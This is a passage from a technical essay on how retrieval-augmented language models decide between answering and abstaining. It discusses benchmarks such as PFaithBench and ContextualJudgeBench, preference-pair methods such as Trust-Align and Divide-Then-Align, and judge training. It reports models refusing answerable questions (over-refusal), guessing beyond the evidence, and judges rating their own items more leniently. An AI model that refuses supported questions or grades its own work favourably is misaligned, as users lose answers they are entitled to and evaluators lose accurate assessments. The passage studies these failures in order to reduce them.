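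The models also rated their own work differently from that of others. On the single-passage items, they passed 91.0% of the items they had written themselves and 82.1% of those by other models. Nova-Pro passed 98.5% of its own multi-document items, while the other models passed 55.5% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet was harsher on itself: it passed 75.7% of its own single-passage items, and the others passed 97.3%. (An appendix puts these two figures at 88.0% and 96.7%, but the direction is the same.)

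These biases were largest for ambiguity and missing information, where the gap often exceeded 30 percentage points. A developer who uses one model to remove evidence from passages would be wise to have a different model check the result, and preferably a person too.

### When a judge infers too much

The opposite error is to treat a plausible inference as something the passages establish. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators and found that they matched 93% of the time. The one disagreement they print is an example of this error. The question was what kind of money to take to the Bahamas, and the passage mentioned that the government had introduced Bahamian dollar notes in 1966. GPT-4o wrote that this "directly implies" the answer. The annotators found the link less direct, because the passage did not state that the Bahamian dollar is the country's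 currency.

I don't think either verdict is absurd. Most readers would correctly guess the Bahamian dollar, but a passage about 1966 doesn't establish what the country uses today or what a visitor needs to bring. The safest response is to mention the notes and flag that the passage doesn't confirm they are still in use.

If the judge accepted only explicit statements, it would handle the Bahamas example correctly, but it would also reject the answer about the library that opens at 9 am for ten hours, which requires only addition. The useful distinction is whether the inference needs a fact that the passages don't contain. The Bahamas answer needs the assumption that notes introduced in 1966 are still current, which the judge may have supplied from its parametric knowledge.

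### Changing only the supporting passage

A model that abstains on a hard question with poor passages and answers an easy one with good passages could be responding to the evidence or to the difficulty of the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two by giving a model the same question twice, once with passages that support the answer and once with the key information removed or replaced but most of the text unchanged. The model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

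Their benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs in four sets:

- 1,000 multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage. To make the evidence insufficient, Zhang and colleagues replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one.
- 762 single-hop questions, which one passage can answer. Qwen3-32B rewrote the passage to remove the answer.
- 791 questions with passages that agree with real-world facts, plus a rewritten version without the answer.
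- The same 791 questions with passages that support a false answer, again with a rewritten version.

Of 39 open models told to answer only from the passages or say "I don't know", 35 over-answered more than they over-refused. The models tested included Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B from 2026.

Comparing the multi-hop and single-hop sets shows the effect of spreading out the evidence. "Right on both" is the share of questions that the model attempted with the evidence and abstained on without it.

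| Model | Over-answering: multi-hop / single-hop | Over-refusal: multi-hop / single-hop | Right on both: multi-hop / single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 32.2% / 18.1% | 5.5% / 5.1% | 63.1% / 76.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 21.9% / 13.3% | 20.2% / 14.4% | 59.0% / 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.2% / 27.7% | 7.2% / 3.5% | 56.0% / 69.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | 41.3% / 26.3% | 4.4% / 1.7% | 54.4% / 72.1% |
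| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 79.1% / 54.5% | 0.9% / 0.3% | 20.6% / 45.4% |

All five made both kinds of error more often on multi-hop questions. They abstained more when the supporting facts were present, although the increase for Qwen3.5-9B was very small, and they answered more when one of the facts was missing. They were therefore worse at telling the two conditions apart. Greater caution alone would have reduced the second kind of error.

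The two sets contain different questions, and Zhang and colleagues removed the evidence in different ways, which weakens the comparison. Replacing one passage in a multi-hop set leaves part of the evidence chain in place, which may encourage guessing. But real search results are often incomplete in the same way, so the result is still concerning.

"Right on both" sounds like a new piece of information, but for capable models it follows almost entirely from the other two rates:

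right on both = 100% − over-answering − over-refusal + reversed responses.

Strong models rarely reverse their responses by answering without the evidence and abstaining with it. Gemma 4 31B, for example, averaged 23.0% over-answering and 7.5% over-refusal. Subtracting these from 100% gives 69.5%, close to its actual score of 69.9%. Llama 3.2 1B reversed its responses on about 11% of questions, so its score adds more information beyond the two error rates. For most models, the pairs are useful mainly because they keep the question constant.

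Thinking also had inconsistent effects. Across the four sets, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's average over-answering from 27.9% to 56.6% and lowered its over-refusal from 6.4% to 2.1%. For Qwen3.5-9B, over-answering fell from 32.1% to 17.3%. These results and the earlier one for Claude 4 Sonnet give little reason to assume that longer reasoning helps a judge find gaps in the evidence more reliably.

### When evidence disagrees with what a model knows

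The last two sets are also worth comparing. They contain the same questions, and the passages in both support an answer, but in one set that answer is false in the real world. Under the plausible-answer test of Joren and colleagues, the passages in both sets should count as sufficient.

Models abstained more when the passages contradicted real-world facts. Over-refusal rose from 13.9% to 45.8% for Qwen3-8B without thinking, from 8.5% to 24.3% for Phi-4 and from 8.9% to 13.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's accuracy, measured against the answer in the passages, fell from 85.5% to 42.1%. That drop is much larger than the rise in its over-refusal, so in many cases it gave an answer the passages did not support.

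A judge could make the same mistake by labelling a passage insufficient because it contradicts what the judge learned in training. This would be especially damaging when a company's documents are newer than the judge's training data, since the retrieval system is there to provide those new facts. Zhang and colleagues tested only answering models, so the size of this effect in judges is uncertain.

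### A model that thought the evidence was gone

How the benchmark was built gives some more direct evidence about models that have to recognise insufficient passages. Qwen3-32B received the question, the answer and a passage, and had to edit the passage until it no longer supported the answer, then explain why the answer was now unknown. Two postgraduate students kept only the passages that really lacked sufficient evidence.

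The model's rewrites were supposed to lack the answer, but human checkers rejected 238 of the 1,000 for single-hop questions and 209 of the 1,000 for counterfactual questions.

The editing instructions may be partly responsible. They told the model to go through the passage sentence by sentence and leave alone any sentence that didn't mention the answer. In the library example, a model following these instructions would remove "The library closes at 7 pm on Fridays" but could keep "On Fridays it opens at 9 am and stays open for ten hours", which still implies that the library closes at 7 pm.

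Muhamed and colleagues found a similar difficulty when evidence could be in several places. Their checkers passed 92.8% of the missing-information items with one passage, but only 72.5% of those with ten. The model writing an item has to remove the fact without leaving enough clues elsewhere for a reader to recover it.

Neither result measures a sufficiency judge's error rate, because Qwen3-32B was editing text. A separate model asked only to label the edited text might have noticed the remaining evidence. Developers who create insufficient passages automatically should still check a sample by hand before treating the intended label as correct.

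### Testing a judge with the same pairs

The paired design would also work for judges. A developer could ask a judge to label each version of a question's passages for sufficiency, then compare its labels with human labels.

| Label with the evidence | Label without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Insufficient | The judge recognised the change |
| Insufficient | Insufficient | The judge missed the evidence or required it to be too explicit |
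| Sufficient | Sufficient | The judge missed the gap or filled it from memory |
| Insufficient | Sufficient | The judge relied on something unrelated, or a label is wrong |

To test how judges handle evidence that is hard to interpret, the developer should add a third version of the passage that supports the answer without stating it. For the library, the three passages would be "closes at 7 pm", "opens at 9 am and stays open for ten hours" and "opens at 9 am". A judge that accepts only the first is checking only whether the answer is stated, and one that accepts all three is probably guessing. The test set should include multi-hop questions, long documents and whatever technical material the system will handle. The developer should report results separately for each, because a good average on short factual questions could hide a serious problem elsewhere.

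Some results suggest that judges could mistake evidence that is hard to interpret for missing evidence. The judge used by Joren and colleagues rejected the passages for more than half of Musique's supposedly answerable questions, though those verdicts may have been correct. Technical subjects may also be difficult for judges. In the multi-document part of RefusalBench, science was the hardest of the five subject areas for refusals and business was the hardest for answers, but those scores are for answering models, not judges.

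### What a model can learn from a judge's blind spot

A judge that misses evidence at random adds noise to the training data, but missing it mainly on one type of question is worse, because the model can learn to abstain on that type of question regardless of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues produced an extreme version of this problem by training models on sufficient evidence from one dataset and insufficient evidence from another.

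They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples several responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With sufficient passages, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. With insufficient passages, an abstention earned 1 point and any answer −1. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-refusal | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-refusal |
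|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

The model in the third row was trained on data in which only multi-hop questions had insufficient evidence. It then abstained on almost all multi-hop questions, even when given every supporting passage, and answered most single-hop questions whether or not the passage contained the answer. It had learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence.

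A judge that accepted simple statements but overlooked evidence spread across passages would bias the training data in the same direction. The effect would probably be weaker, since a real judge would get some multi-hop questions right. It would also be hard to detect if the developer tested the model with labels from the same judge, because the mistaken abstentions would match the labels.

When a model trains on both versions of each question, it can't learn to predict the label from the question alone. This training cut over-answering by more than two-thirds on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. It also raised over-refusal slightly, by about two points on single-hop questions and four on multi-hop ones. In a separate experiment with three models, performance peaked when about half the examples had sufficient evidence and half did not. Pairing still depends on correct labels, however,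 and Zhang and colleagues checked their test passages by hand but left the rewritten training passages unchecked. Some of the examples that rewarded abstention therefore probably still contained enough evidence to answer.

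## Turning sufficiency labels into preference pairs

A sufficiency label records only whether the passages support an answer, so the developer still has to write or collect the two responses in each preference pair. For the question about the library's closing time on Fridays, the developer can use the same three responses whether or not the passages are sufficient.

| Response | Sufficient: opens at 9 am for ten hours | Insufficient: opens at 9 am |
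|---|---|---|
| "It closes at 7 pm." | Chosen | Rejected |
| "The passages don't give a closing time." | Rejected | Chosen |
| "It closes at 5 pm." | Rejected | Rejected |

The preference between the first two responses reverses when the evidence changes, so the model can get both pairs right only by checking the passages. Pairs that reject "5 pm" train the model to read the passages correctly when they are sufficient and not to guess when they aren't.

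A developer can use the same abstention as the chosen response for every question labelled "insufficient", but needs the correct answer to each question labelled "sufficient". Trust-Align and Divide-Then-Align both use the gold answers in public datasets. A developer working with users' own questions would need people or another model to supply the answers.

Both datasets base their rejected responses on mistakes that models actually made, because training a model to avoid a mistake it would never make achieves little.

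### How Trust-Align builds its pairs

Song and colleagues designed Trust-Align for models that answer from documents and cite them. Its labels are based on gold claims and the entailment model TRUE, so no chat model judges sufficiency.

They started with about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 (Reddit requests for simple explanations). To favour questions that need documents, they had the language model Mixtral-8x7B rate how hard each group of similar questions would be to answer without them. They then retrieved 100 documents per question and picked five that together contained as many of the gold answers as the full hundred.

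Next they varied the documents. For answerable versions of a question, they combined documents that support different gold claims, so the documents might support the whole answer in one version and only part of it in another. For unanswerable versions, they chose documents that resemble the supporting ones but entail no gold claim. This produced about 70,000 question-document sets, or roughly seven per question.

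Near misses resemble what real searches often return, but they are also the most likely to be mislabelled. In the human check by Joren and colleagues, TRUE labelled more than a quarter of the sufficient passages insufficient. If it makes this mistake on a document that implies the answer without stating it, the document can end up among the near misses, and the resulting pair trains the model to abstain on a question it could have answered.

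For unanswerable sets, the chosen response is always the same apology for not finding an answer in the search results. For answerable sets, it contains only the gold claims that the documents support. On ASQA and ELI5, GPT-4 joins these claims into a natural response and tags each one. A program then replaces the tags with citations to as few documents as possible. GPT-4 doesn't rewrite QAMPARI's gold answers because they are already lists of names, as the response should be.

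To get rejected responses, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets and ran it on all 70,000 sets. It made at least one error in 40,985 responses. They scored the severity of each response by multiplying the size of each error by a weight and adding the results.

| Error | Responses affected | Size of the error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | 13,067 | 1 | 0.50 |
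| Over-refusal | 8,786 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate claims | 14,783 | 1 − answer score | 0.40 |
| Unneeded citations | 12,656 | 1 − citation precision | 0.34 |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 1 − citation recall | 0.26 |

Suppose a response has an answer score of 0.5, no unneeded citations, and citations that support half of its statements. Its severity is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.33. An unnecessary abstention has a severity of 0.50, so it ranks as the worse error.

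Song and colleagues kept the most severe half of the errors on answerable questions and the most severe half on unanswerable ones, which left about 19,000 pairs. They chose half mainly to limit cost. Llama 3 8B did better overall on QAMPARI and ELI5 when they trained it on only the most severe quarter than when they trained it on half.

The ranking is of little use for unanswerable questions. The published counts list over-answers separately from the three content and citation errors, so every over-answer would score 0.50. A complete fabrication would tie with a correct answer from memory, and selecting the top half would mean choosing among tied answers.

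Because each question starts with several document sets, the data could teach the model to compare evidence instead of recognising types of question, the shortcut that Zhang and colleagues produced in their mismatched training. But a set is kept only if Llama 2 made a serious error on it, so many questions may be left with only their answerable or only their unanswerable version. Song and colleagues also used these pairs to train Qwen 2.5, Phi-3.5 and newer Llama models, whose mistakes may differ from Llama 2's.

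### What the GPT-4 critic did

Song and colleagues compared their method with one in which GPT-4 acts as a critic. GPT-4 received the question, the correct answers, the documents supporting them and a response to correct. It found errors and missing answers, revised the response as little as possible, then checked each statement against the documents and fixed the citations. Because GPT-4 was given the answers and wasn't asked to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, the comparison doesn't test whether a language model could replace the gold claims and entailment model.

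The comparison used Llama 2 7B. The overall score is the average of three parts: answering and abstaining on the right questions, giving correct answers, and citing properly. Each cell gives Trust-Align's result and then the critic's.

| Test set | Overall | Answering or abstaining | Correct answers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 67.5 / 66.2 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 52.5 / 54.9 | 83.9 / 78.5 |
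| QAMPARI | 51.8 / 50.0 | 71.8 / 70.3 | 32.1 / 30.8 | 51.3 / 48.9 |
| ELI5 | 44.8 / 40.6 | 63.3 / 62.2 | 22.5 / 17.3 | 48.4 / 42.4 |

Trust-Align's lead comes mostly from citations and, on ELI5, from correct answers. It was ahead by only 0.8 to 1.5 points on the decision to answer or abstain. The result supports building responses from known claims when they are available, but it isn't evidence against using a judge to label sufficiency.

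### The four quadrants of Divide-Then-Align

Divide-Then-Align combines GPT-4o's label for the passages with a second label for whether the model already knows the answer. Sun and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions and retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each. They then asked the model each question ten times without passages, and counted it as knowing the answer only if the gold answer appeared in all ten responses.

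The two labels give four quadrants, and each has its own pairs.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Gold answer | Abstention |
| Yes | No | Gold answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; abstention |
| No | Yes | Gold answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; abstention |
| No | No | Abstention | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; gold answer |

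The final set has 10,000 pairs. The abstention is a fixed sentence, as in Trust-Align, but here it states that the question is beyond both the references and the model's own knowledge.

When Sun and colleagues left out the wrong answers, so that every remaining pair compared a gold answer with an abstention, abstention recall fell from 65.0% to 38.5%. Precision rose from 61.7% to 80.6% because the model abstained much less often. A model apparently needs pairs that rank an abstention above its own wrong answers to learn to stop giving those answers.

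Oddly, the last row trains the model to avoid a correct answer. In the copper horse armor example, the passages don't give the number of armor points, and a model trained before the item existed can't have learned it. If the model responds "4", it has guessed correctly, but it could just as easily have responded "8". Rewarding "4" would encourage such guesses, most of which will be wrong. Sun and colleagues reject the gold answer to avoid encouraging "unfounded speculation". Trust-Align can have the same effect, because it treats any answer to an unanswerable question as an error, even if the answer is true.

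This reasoning works well for lucky guesses, but the test for what a model knows is so strict that it also excludes answers the model usually gets right. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as not knowing the answer. If the passages don't contain the answer either, the pair trains the model to abstain on a question it nearly always gets right. A lower threshold would keep some of these answers but also let through more guesses.

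Mistakes by the judge also do more harm in this quadrant. If GPT-4o overlooks evidence for the gold answer in the passages, that answer becomes a rejected response, and the model being trained learns to avoid the answer it should have given.

One of the labels records whether the model already knows the answer, so the developer has to repeat the labelling for each model. On TriviaQA's test questions, Llama 2 7B knew about 29% of the answers by this measure, and Llama 2 13B knew about 51%. For the same question with the same poor passages, the preferred response can therefore be an abstention for the smaller model and an answer for the larger one.

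### Whether remembered answers should count

Trust-Align and Divide-Then-Align label different responses as preferred when the model can answer a question but the passages don't contain the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* gives an example in which a model could name Kaepernick's team but abstained when it received irrelevant passages. Trust-Align would label the abstention as preferred, whereas Divide-Then-Align would label "San Francisco 49ers" as preferred, provided the model gave that answer every time it was asked without passages.

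Song and colleagues compare RAG to a reading comprehension test, in which answers must come from the text, not from what the reader already knows. A remembered answer has no document to cite, so the user can't check it. They add that if a test gives credit for remembered answers, a model can score well without using the documents. They accept that models should use their own knowledge in many applications, and restrict their claims to systems that must support everything they say with the documents.

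There is also some evidence that memory is a source of errors. On QAMPARI, an average of 28% of the wrong items from Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared nowhere in the documents, compared with 4% for Llama 3 8B after Trust-Align training. But most of Claude's wrong items did appear in the documents, so restricting a model to its documents would still leave many of these errors.

Sun and colleagues argue that a RAG system should abstain only when neither the retrieved passages nor the model's parametric knowledge supplies the answer. They criticise Trust-Align for ignoring parametric knowledge, because its rule discards correct answers that the system could have given.

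How much the choice of rule matters depends on the questions. In the test data for Llama 2 7B, the disputed quadrant held 1% of Natural Questions, 4% of WebQuestions and 10% of TriviaQA. For Llama 2 13B, it held 3%, 5% and 18%. Larger models know more, so the choice affects more of their answers. It probably affects very few questions about a company's internal documents, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

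*RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) relies more on the model's memory than Divide-Then-Align does. It asks a model each question with and without passages and keeps the cases in which exactly one of the two answers is right. The right answer becomes the chosen response, even when it came from the model's memory and the passages led to the wrong one. The paper reports accuracy 4–10% higher than ordinary RAG on four datasets.

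This selection drops every question that the model gets wrong both ways, which are the questions Divide-Then-Align uses to teach abstention. The method also uses the gold answer to decide which source to trust, but once deployed, the model has to decide without one. If the documents are newer than the model, a remembered answer may be out of date, and a model trained to prefer its memory in some conflicts could repeat it.

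Yan and colleagues also raise a technical objection to mixing sources in one pair. Some methods take an answer that the model gave without passages and use it as a response to the question with passages. The model may assign that answer a very low probability once the passages are included. In that case, they argue, preference training may not shift the probabilities enough to change the model's output. The objection applies most directly to Divide-Then-Align's pairs for questions where the model knows the answer but the passages are poor, because the passages may have made the chosen response improbable.

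### One boundary or two

Sun and colleagues tested their two-source rule against simpler ones, starting from a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to cope with poor passages. They trained one model on pairs that took both sources into account, a second to answer only when the passages contained the answer, as in Trust-Align, and a third to answer only when it already knew the answer.

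| Training rule | Accuracy | Correct when only the passages have the answer | Correct when only the model knows it | Abstains when neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 64.1% | 52.8% | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| Passages only | 58.9% | 41.7% | 43.4% | 77.3% |
| Model's knowledge only | 45.8% | 23.1% | 39.3% | 71.1% |

The accuracy figures use the two-source rule, which counts an abstention as correct only when both sources fail. A model that followed the passages-only rule perfectly would therefore be marked wrong whenever it abstained on a question it could have answered from memory. The passages-only model did slightly better on abstention alone, where the harmonic mean of precision and recall was 64.1% to 63.3%.

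The scoring doesn't explain the whole difference, though. When the passages contain an answer that the model couldn't give without them, it should answer under both rules, but the passages-only model was right 11 points less often than the two-source model. It abstained on about 48% of all questions, including some that it should have answered under either rule, while the two-source model abstained on 36%.

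Trust-Align's rule gives credit for abstaining whenever the passages lack the answer and none for answers from memory. Under that rule, a rough rescoring from the published figures puts the two-source model between 59% and 61% and the passages-only model between 56% and 60%. The ranges cover the possible rates at which each model abstained on questions it could answer only from memory. The calculation assumes that the sample of 3,000 test questions had the same mix as the full test sets. The two-source model would probably still lead, but by less than the original five points. Sun and colleagues report a single training run, so a gap that small could disappear in another.

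The test therefore gives some reason to prefer two-source pairs for general knowledge questions. It provides little evidence about systems where an uncited answer is unacceptable, because the two-source model was trained to give uncited answers and often did.

A response could also partly satisfy both rules. For the Kaepernick question, it could say that the passages don't name his team, then give the 49ers as general knowledge that the user should check. The user would get the answer and know that it didn't come from the passages. Neither dataset includes a chosen response like this, because each uses one fixed sentence for abstention.

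### Pairs that teach a model to flag a gap

A program can easily count abstentions that use a fixed sentence. Song and colleagues told models to abstain with one exact phrase and no explanation, then detected it by approximate text matching. Matching worked badly when models chose their own words. One model, asked who killed the man in *Thelma & Louise*, discussed the film's ending and then said the search results contained no clear answer. This counted as an abstention in the human check, but the program missed it. Song and colleagues switched to GPT-4o to classify such responses.

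A fixed sentence can't specify what is missing or include the part of the answer that the passages support. To do either, the chosen response has to be an uncertainty flag.

Trust-Align only partly handles questions that the documents answer in part. If the documents support three of ten names on a list, the question counts as answerable, and the chosen response contains only those three. The model therefore learns to leave out unsupported names. But the method has no step that adds a note about the other seven, so the user may take the three names for the full list. For the admissions question Mohammadi describes, a response built this way would cover the degree and the English score but could omit the grade average, with no note that it is missing.

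*PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs in which the chosen answer is complete and the rejected one is incomplete. The model receives up to five documents that together contain every part of the answer, and the chosen response includes all the parts. To get a rejected response, the researchers remove some of the documents, let the model answer from the rest, and keep the result if it is incomplete. Both responses are then shown with the full set of documents, so the model learns to use all of them. For a second group of pairs, the researchers add four irrelevant or unhelpful documents and use the resulting incomplete answers as the rejected responses.

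The full training process raised correctness by an average of 14 percentage points across three models and four question sets. Wu and colleagues measured correctness by checking whether the response contained the expected short answers. This is a reasonable test of completeness, but responses get no credit for pointing out a gap.

Removing documents could also produce pairs for uncertainty flags. The developer would keep the reduced set of documents as the input and change which response is chosen. Suppose a user asks when the library's reading room and lending desk close on Fridays, and the remaining passages give only the reading room's hours.

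| Response | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The reading room closes at 5 pm. The passages don't give the lending desk's hours." | Chosen | Gives what the passages support and names the gap |
| "The reading room closes at 5 pm and the lending desk at 8 pm." | Rejected | Invents or remembers the second time |
| "The reading room closes at 5 pm." | Rejected | Hides the gap |
| "The passages don't answer this question." | Rejected | Withholds the time they do give |

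Each rejected response targets a different mistake, so the developer would need all three. If the pairs rejected only the invented time, the model could learn to abstain completely whenever a question has several parts, and if they rejected only the complete abstention, it could learn to invent the missing information. The data should also include pairs with the original documents, where the complete answer is chosen and an answer with an unnecessary warning is rejected. Otherwise the model might add a warning to every response.

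A single sufficiency label doesn't show which information is missing. Trust-Align's data could, because it records which document supports which gold claim, and so which claims have no support. But TRUE's mistakes would carry over here as well. If TRUE fails to detect the lending desk's hours in the passages, the chosen response will wrongly describe them as missing.

A model that writes the chosen responses from a list of missing claims might reveal those claims, for example by stating that the passages don't confirm that the desk closes at 8 pm. The flag should identify the missing detail using only the question. When the question asks for an open-ended list, the passages may not show how many items are missing. If they name three of a director's films, a chosen response that mentions seven others would teach the model to claim knowledge it doesn't have. The evidence supports only a response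 such as "The passages name these three, and there may be others."

Neither Song and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues built pairs this way, so their results can't show how well it would work. A fair test would score the supported and unsupported parts of each question separately, as Mohammadi did for prompt instructions. It would need to count invented details, supported facts the model left out, and gaps it flagged that didn't exist.

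## Using fine-tuned judges to rank answers against abstentions

A developer can also build preference pairs without a sufficiency label. The model responds to each question several times, and a judge picks the best and worst responses to form the pair. Nobody has to write the responses, and the pairs reflect the model's own current mistakes. But an abstention's rank depends on what the judge reads and which criteria it applies, and a judge with unsuitable criteria can rank a lucky guess above a proper abstention.

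### How ConsJudge trains its judge

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, introduced a method called ConsJudge in February 2025. Language models often change their verdicts when the judging prompt changes. ConsJudge treats agreement across prompts as a sign of a good verdict and trains the judge to give verdicts of that kind. The prompts draw on four criteria:

- **Hallucination:** whether the response contradicts the gold answer.
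- **Completeness:** how much of the gold answer's information it contains.
- **Coherence:** whether it is logical and fluent.
- **Semantic consistency:** whether it means the same as the gold answer, even in different words.

Liu and colleagues combined the four criteria into eight sets: each criterion alone, two pairs, one group of three, and all four together. Training then takes three steps.

1. Four language models each answer a question. The judge receives the question, the gold answer and the four responses, and picks the best and the worst with its reasons. It does this eight times, once for each set of criteria.
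2. An embedding model converts each judgment into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A judgment's score is its average similarity to all eight: Sᵢ = (1/8) Σⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), where eᵢ is the list for judgment i.
3. The judgment with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest score the rejected one. DPO trains the judge on that pair.

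Agreement among the eight judgments provides a training signal without a larger model or human ratings. But all eight come from the same model, so they can share the same mistake. The agreement score also compares whole texts, including the reasons, so two judgments that pick different winners could still score as similar.

Liu and colleagues tested each judge on three question sets by having it choose among sampled responses and counting how often its top choice was correct. The Llama 3 8B judge scored 52.3% when they selected its training pairs by agreement and 50.5% when they selected them at random. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference was only 0.3 points. Removing the gold answer from the prompt lowered the scores much more, to 41.1% for Llama and 46.6% for Qwen. Most of the judges' ability to pick correct answers therefore seems to come from seeing the gold answer.

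That reliance can cause mistakes when the gold answer is poor. For one question in the paper, about the virulence factors of anthrax, the gold answer is "Bacillus anthracis", the bacterium itself. One response answers the question by listing lethal factor, edema factor and an antiphagocytic factor. The trained judge instead picked a response that called the factors proteins produced by Bacillus anthracis without naming any. Liu and colleagues present this as a success, but the untrained judge picked the list, which seems to be the better choice.

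### Training the generator on the judge's choices

For each training question, the generator writes two responses with the top five retrieved documents and two without any. The trained judge applies all four criteria at once and picks the best and the worst. DPO then trains the generator on those pairs, which came from about 20,800 questions.

The table shows how a Llama 3 8B generator performed after training with three different ways of picking the pairs. The automatic metric is either answer matching or word overlap, depending on the dataset.

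| Test set | Automatic metric | Untrained Llama 3 8B judge | ConsJudge (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.96 | 46.63 | 48.78 |
| HotpotQA | 36.95 | 32.84 | 37.54 |
| TriviaQA | 86.83 | 85.13 | 88.26 |
| ASQA | 41.55 | 40.69 | 42.44 |
| MS MARCO | 84.80 | 88.15 | 88.25 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 82.66 | 88.31 | 88.87 |
| Average | 63.63 | 63.63 | 65.69 |

Training the judge improved the average by about two points, mostly because of gains on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. With a smaller generator, MiniCPM 2.4B, the improvement was 0.2 points for the Llama judge and 0.8 for the Qwen judge. On Natural Questions, simple answer matching did slightly better than ConsJudge.

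These scores measure whether responses match or resemble the gold answer. For the last two sets, GLM-4-plus, a larger model, rated the responses using a prompt that included the gold answer. None of the tests gives credit for abstaining when the documents lack the answer, so a generator could improve on all six while over-answering more often.

### When a correct guess beats an abstention

The ConsJudge prompt contains the question, the gold answer and the four responses, but not the retrieved passages. The judge therefore can't distinguish answers supported by the passages from guesses, and none of its criteria covers whether the model should have abstained.

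In the earlier copper horse armor question, the wiki pages covered only other materials. The gold answer is 4. The generator might produce these four responses.

| Response | Written with passages? | Contradicts the gold answer? | Gives the gold answer? | Likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 armor points." | No | No | Yes | Best |
| "The passages don't give its armor points." | Yes | No | No | Below the correct guess |
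| "0, because no such item exists." | Yes | Yes | No | Worst, or close to it |
| "8 armor points." | No | Yes | No | Worst, or close to it |

This ranking is an inference from the prompt and the criteria; Liu and colleagues did not measure it. If it is right, the chosen response is a guess, ranked above the proper abstention. The abstention could even come last, because failing to fully answer the question is a fault under the prompt's description of completeness. Training on such a pair would raise the probability of a number that the passages don't contain.

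Without the lucky "4", the abstention might win because it is the only response that doesn't contradict the gold answer. But sampling more responses makes it more likely that one is a lucky guess. Suppose the model guesses three times and abstains once, and each guess independently has a 20% chance of being right. The chance that at least one guess is right, and so beats the abstention, is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, even though four out of five guesses are wrong. Divide-Then-Align avoids this by rejecting even a correct guess.

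The gold answer does protect against a different error, which is preferring an abstention when the answer is only implied. If the library's opening hours only imply that it closes at 7 pm, a judge without the gold answer could miss the inference and prefer the abstention. ConsJudge is therefore more likely to encourage over-answering than over-refusal.

### An order of criteria that starts with refusal

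A judge that reads the passages can rank abstentions properly only if it can tell when they are justified. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested this with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs published in March 2025. The judge receives a question, some context and two responses, without the gold answer. It should compare the responses in a fixed order:

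1. **Refusal:** if one response abstains and the other answers, prefer whichever the context justifies.
2. **Faithfulness:** if both answer, prefer the one whose claims the context better supports.
3. **Completeness:** if both are equally faithful, prefer the one that covers more of the question.
4. **Conciseness:** if both are equally complete, prefer the one with less unnecessary material.

Each criterion matters only when the earlier ones end in a tie, so a thorough and fluent answer can't make up for having no support, as it could if the scores were added up.

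Xu and colleagues checked the order against 411 pairs of summaries that people had already rated. The preferred summary was at least as factual in 94% of pairs, had less missing information in 89% and less irrelevant information in 74%. This supports the order of the last three criteria but doesn't test whether refusal should come first, because summaries rarely involve abstaining.

Two parts of the benchmark, with 250 pairs each, test refusal. In the answerable part, the judge should prefer a good answer to a needless refusal. A model wrote these refusals under instructions to be convincing and to name specific information that was supposedly missing. In the unanswerable part, the refusal is correct, and the rejected answer comes from a model whose prompt required it to answer.

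Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Xu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge was right both times. A judge that always picked the first response would be right once per pair, giving it 50% accuracy overall but 0% consistent accuracy. Random choice gives a consistent accuracy of 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

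### How judges scored on refusals

OpenAI's o1 had the best overall consistent accuracy, averaging 55.3% across all eight parts of the benchmark. It scored only 15.3% on conciseness in question answering, and its results on refusal were very uneven.

| Judge | Answerable: prefers the answer | Unanswerable: prefers the refusal | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 72.2% |
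| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% | 64.8% |
| SFRJudge 70B | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 82.4% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| A judge that always picks the answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, had a lower average than the baseline in the last row, a judge that never preferred a refusal. Most of the other models in the table were also much better at rejecting needless refusals than at recognising necessary ones.

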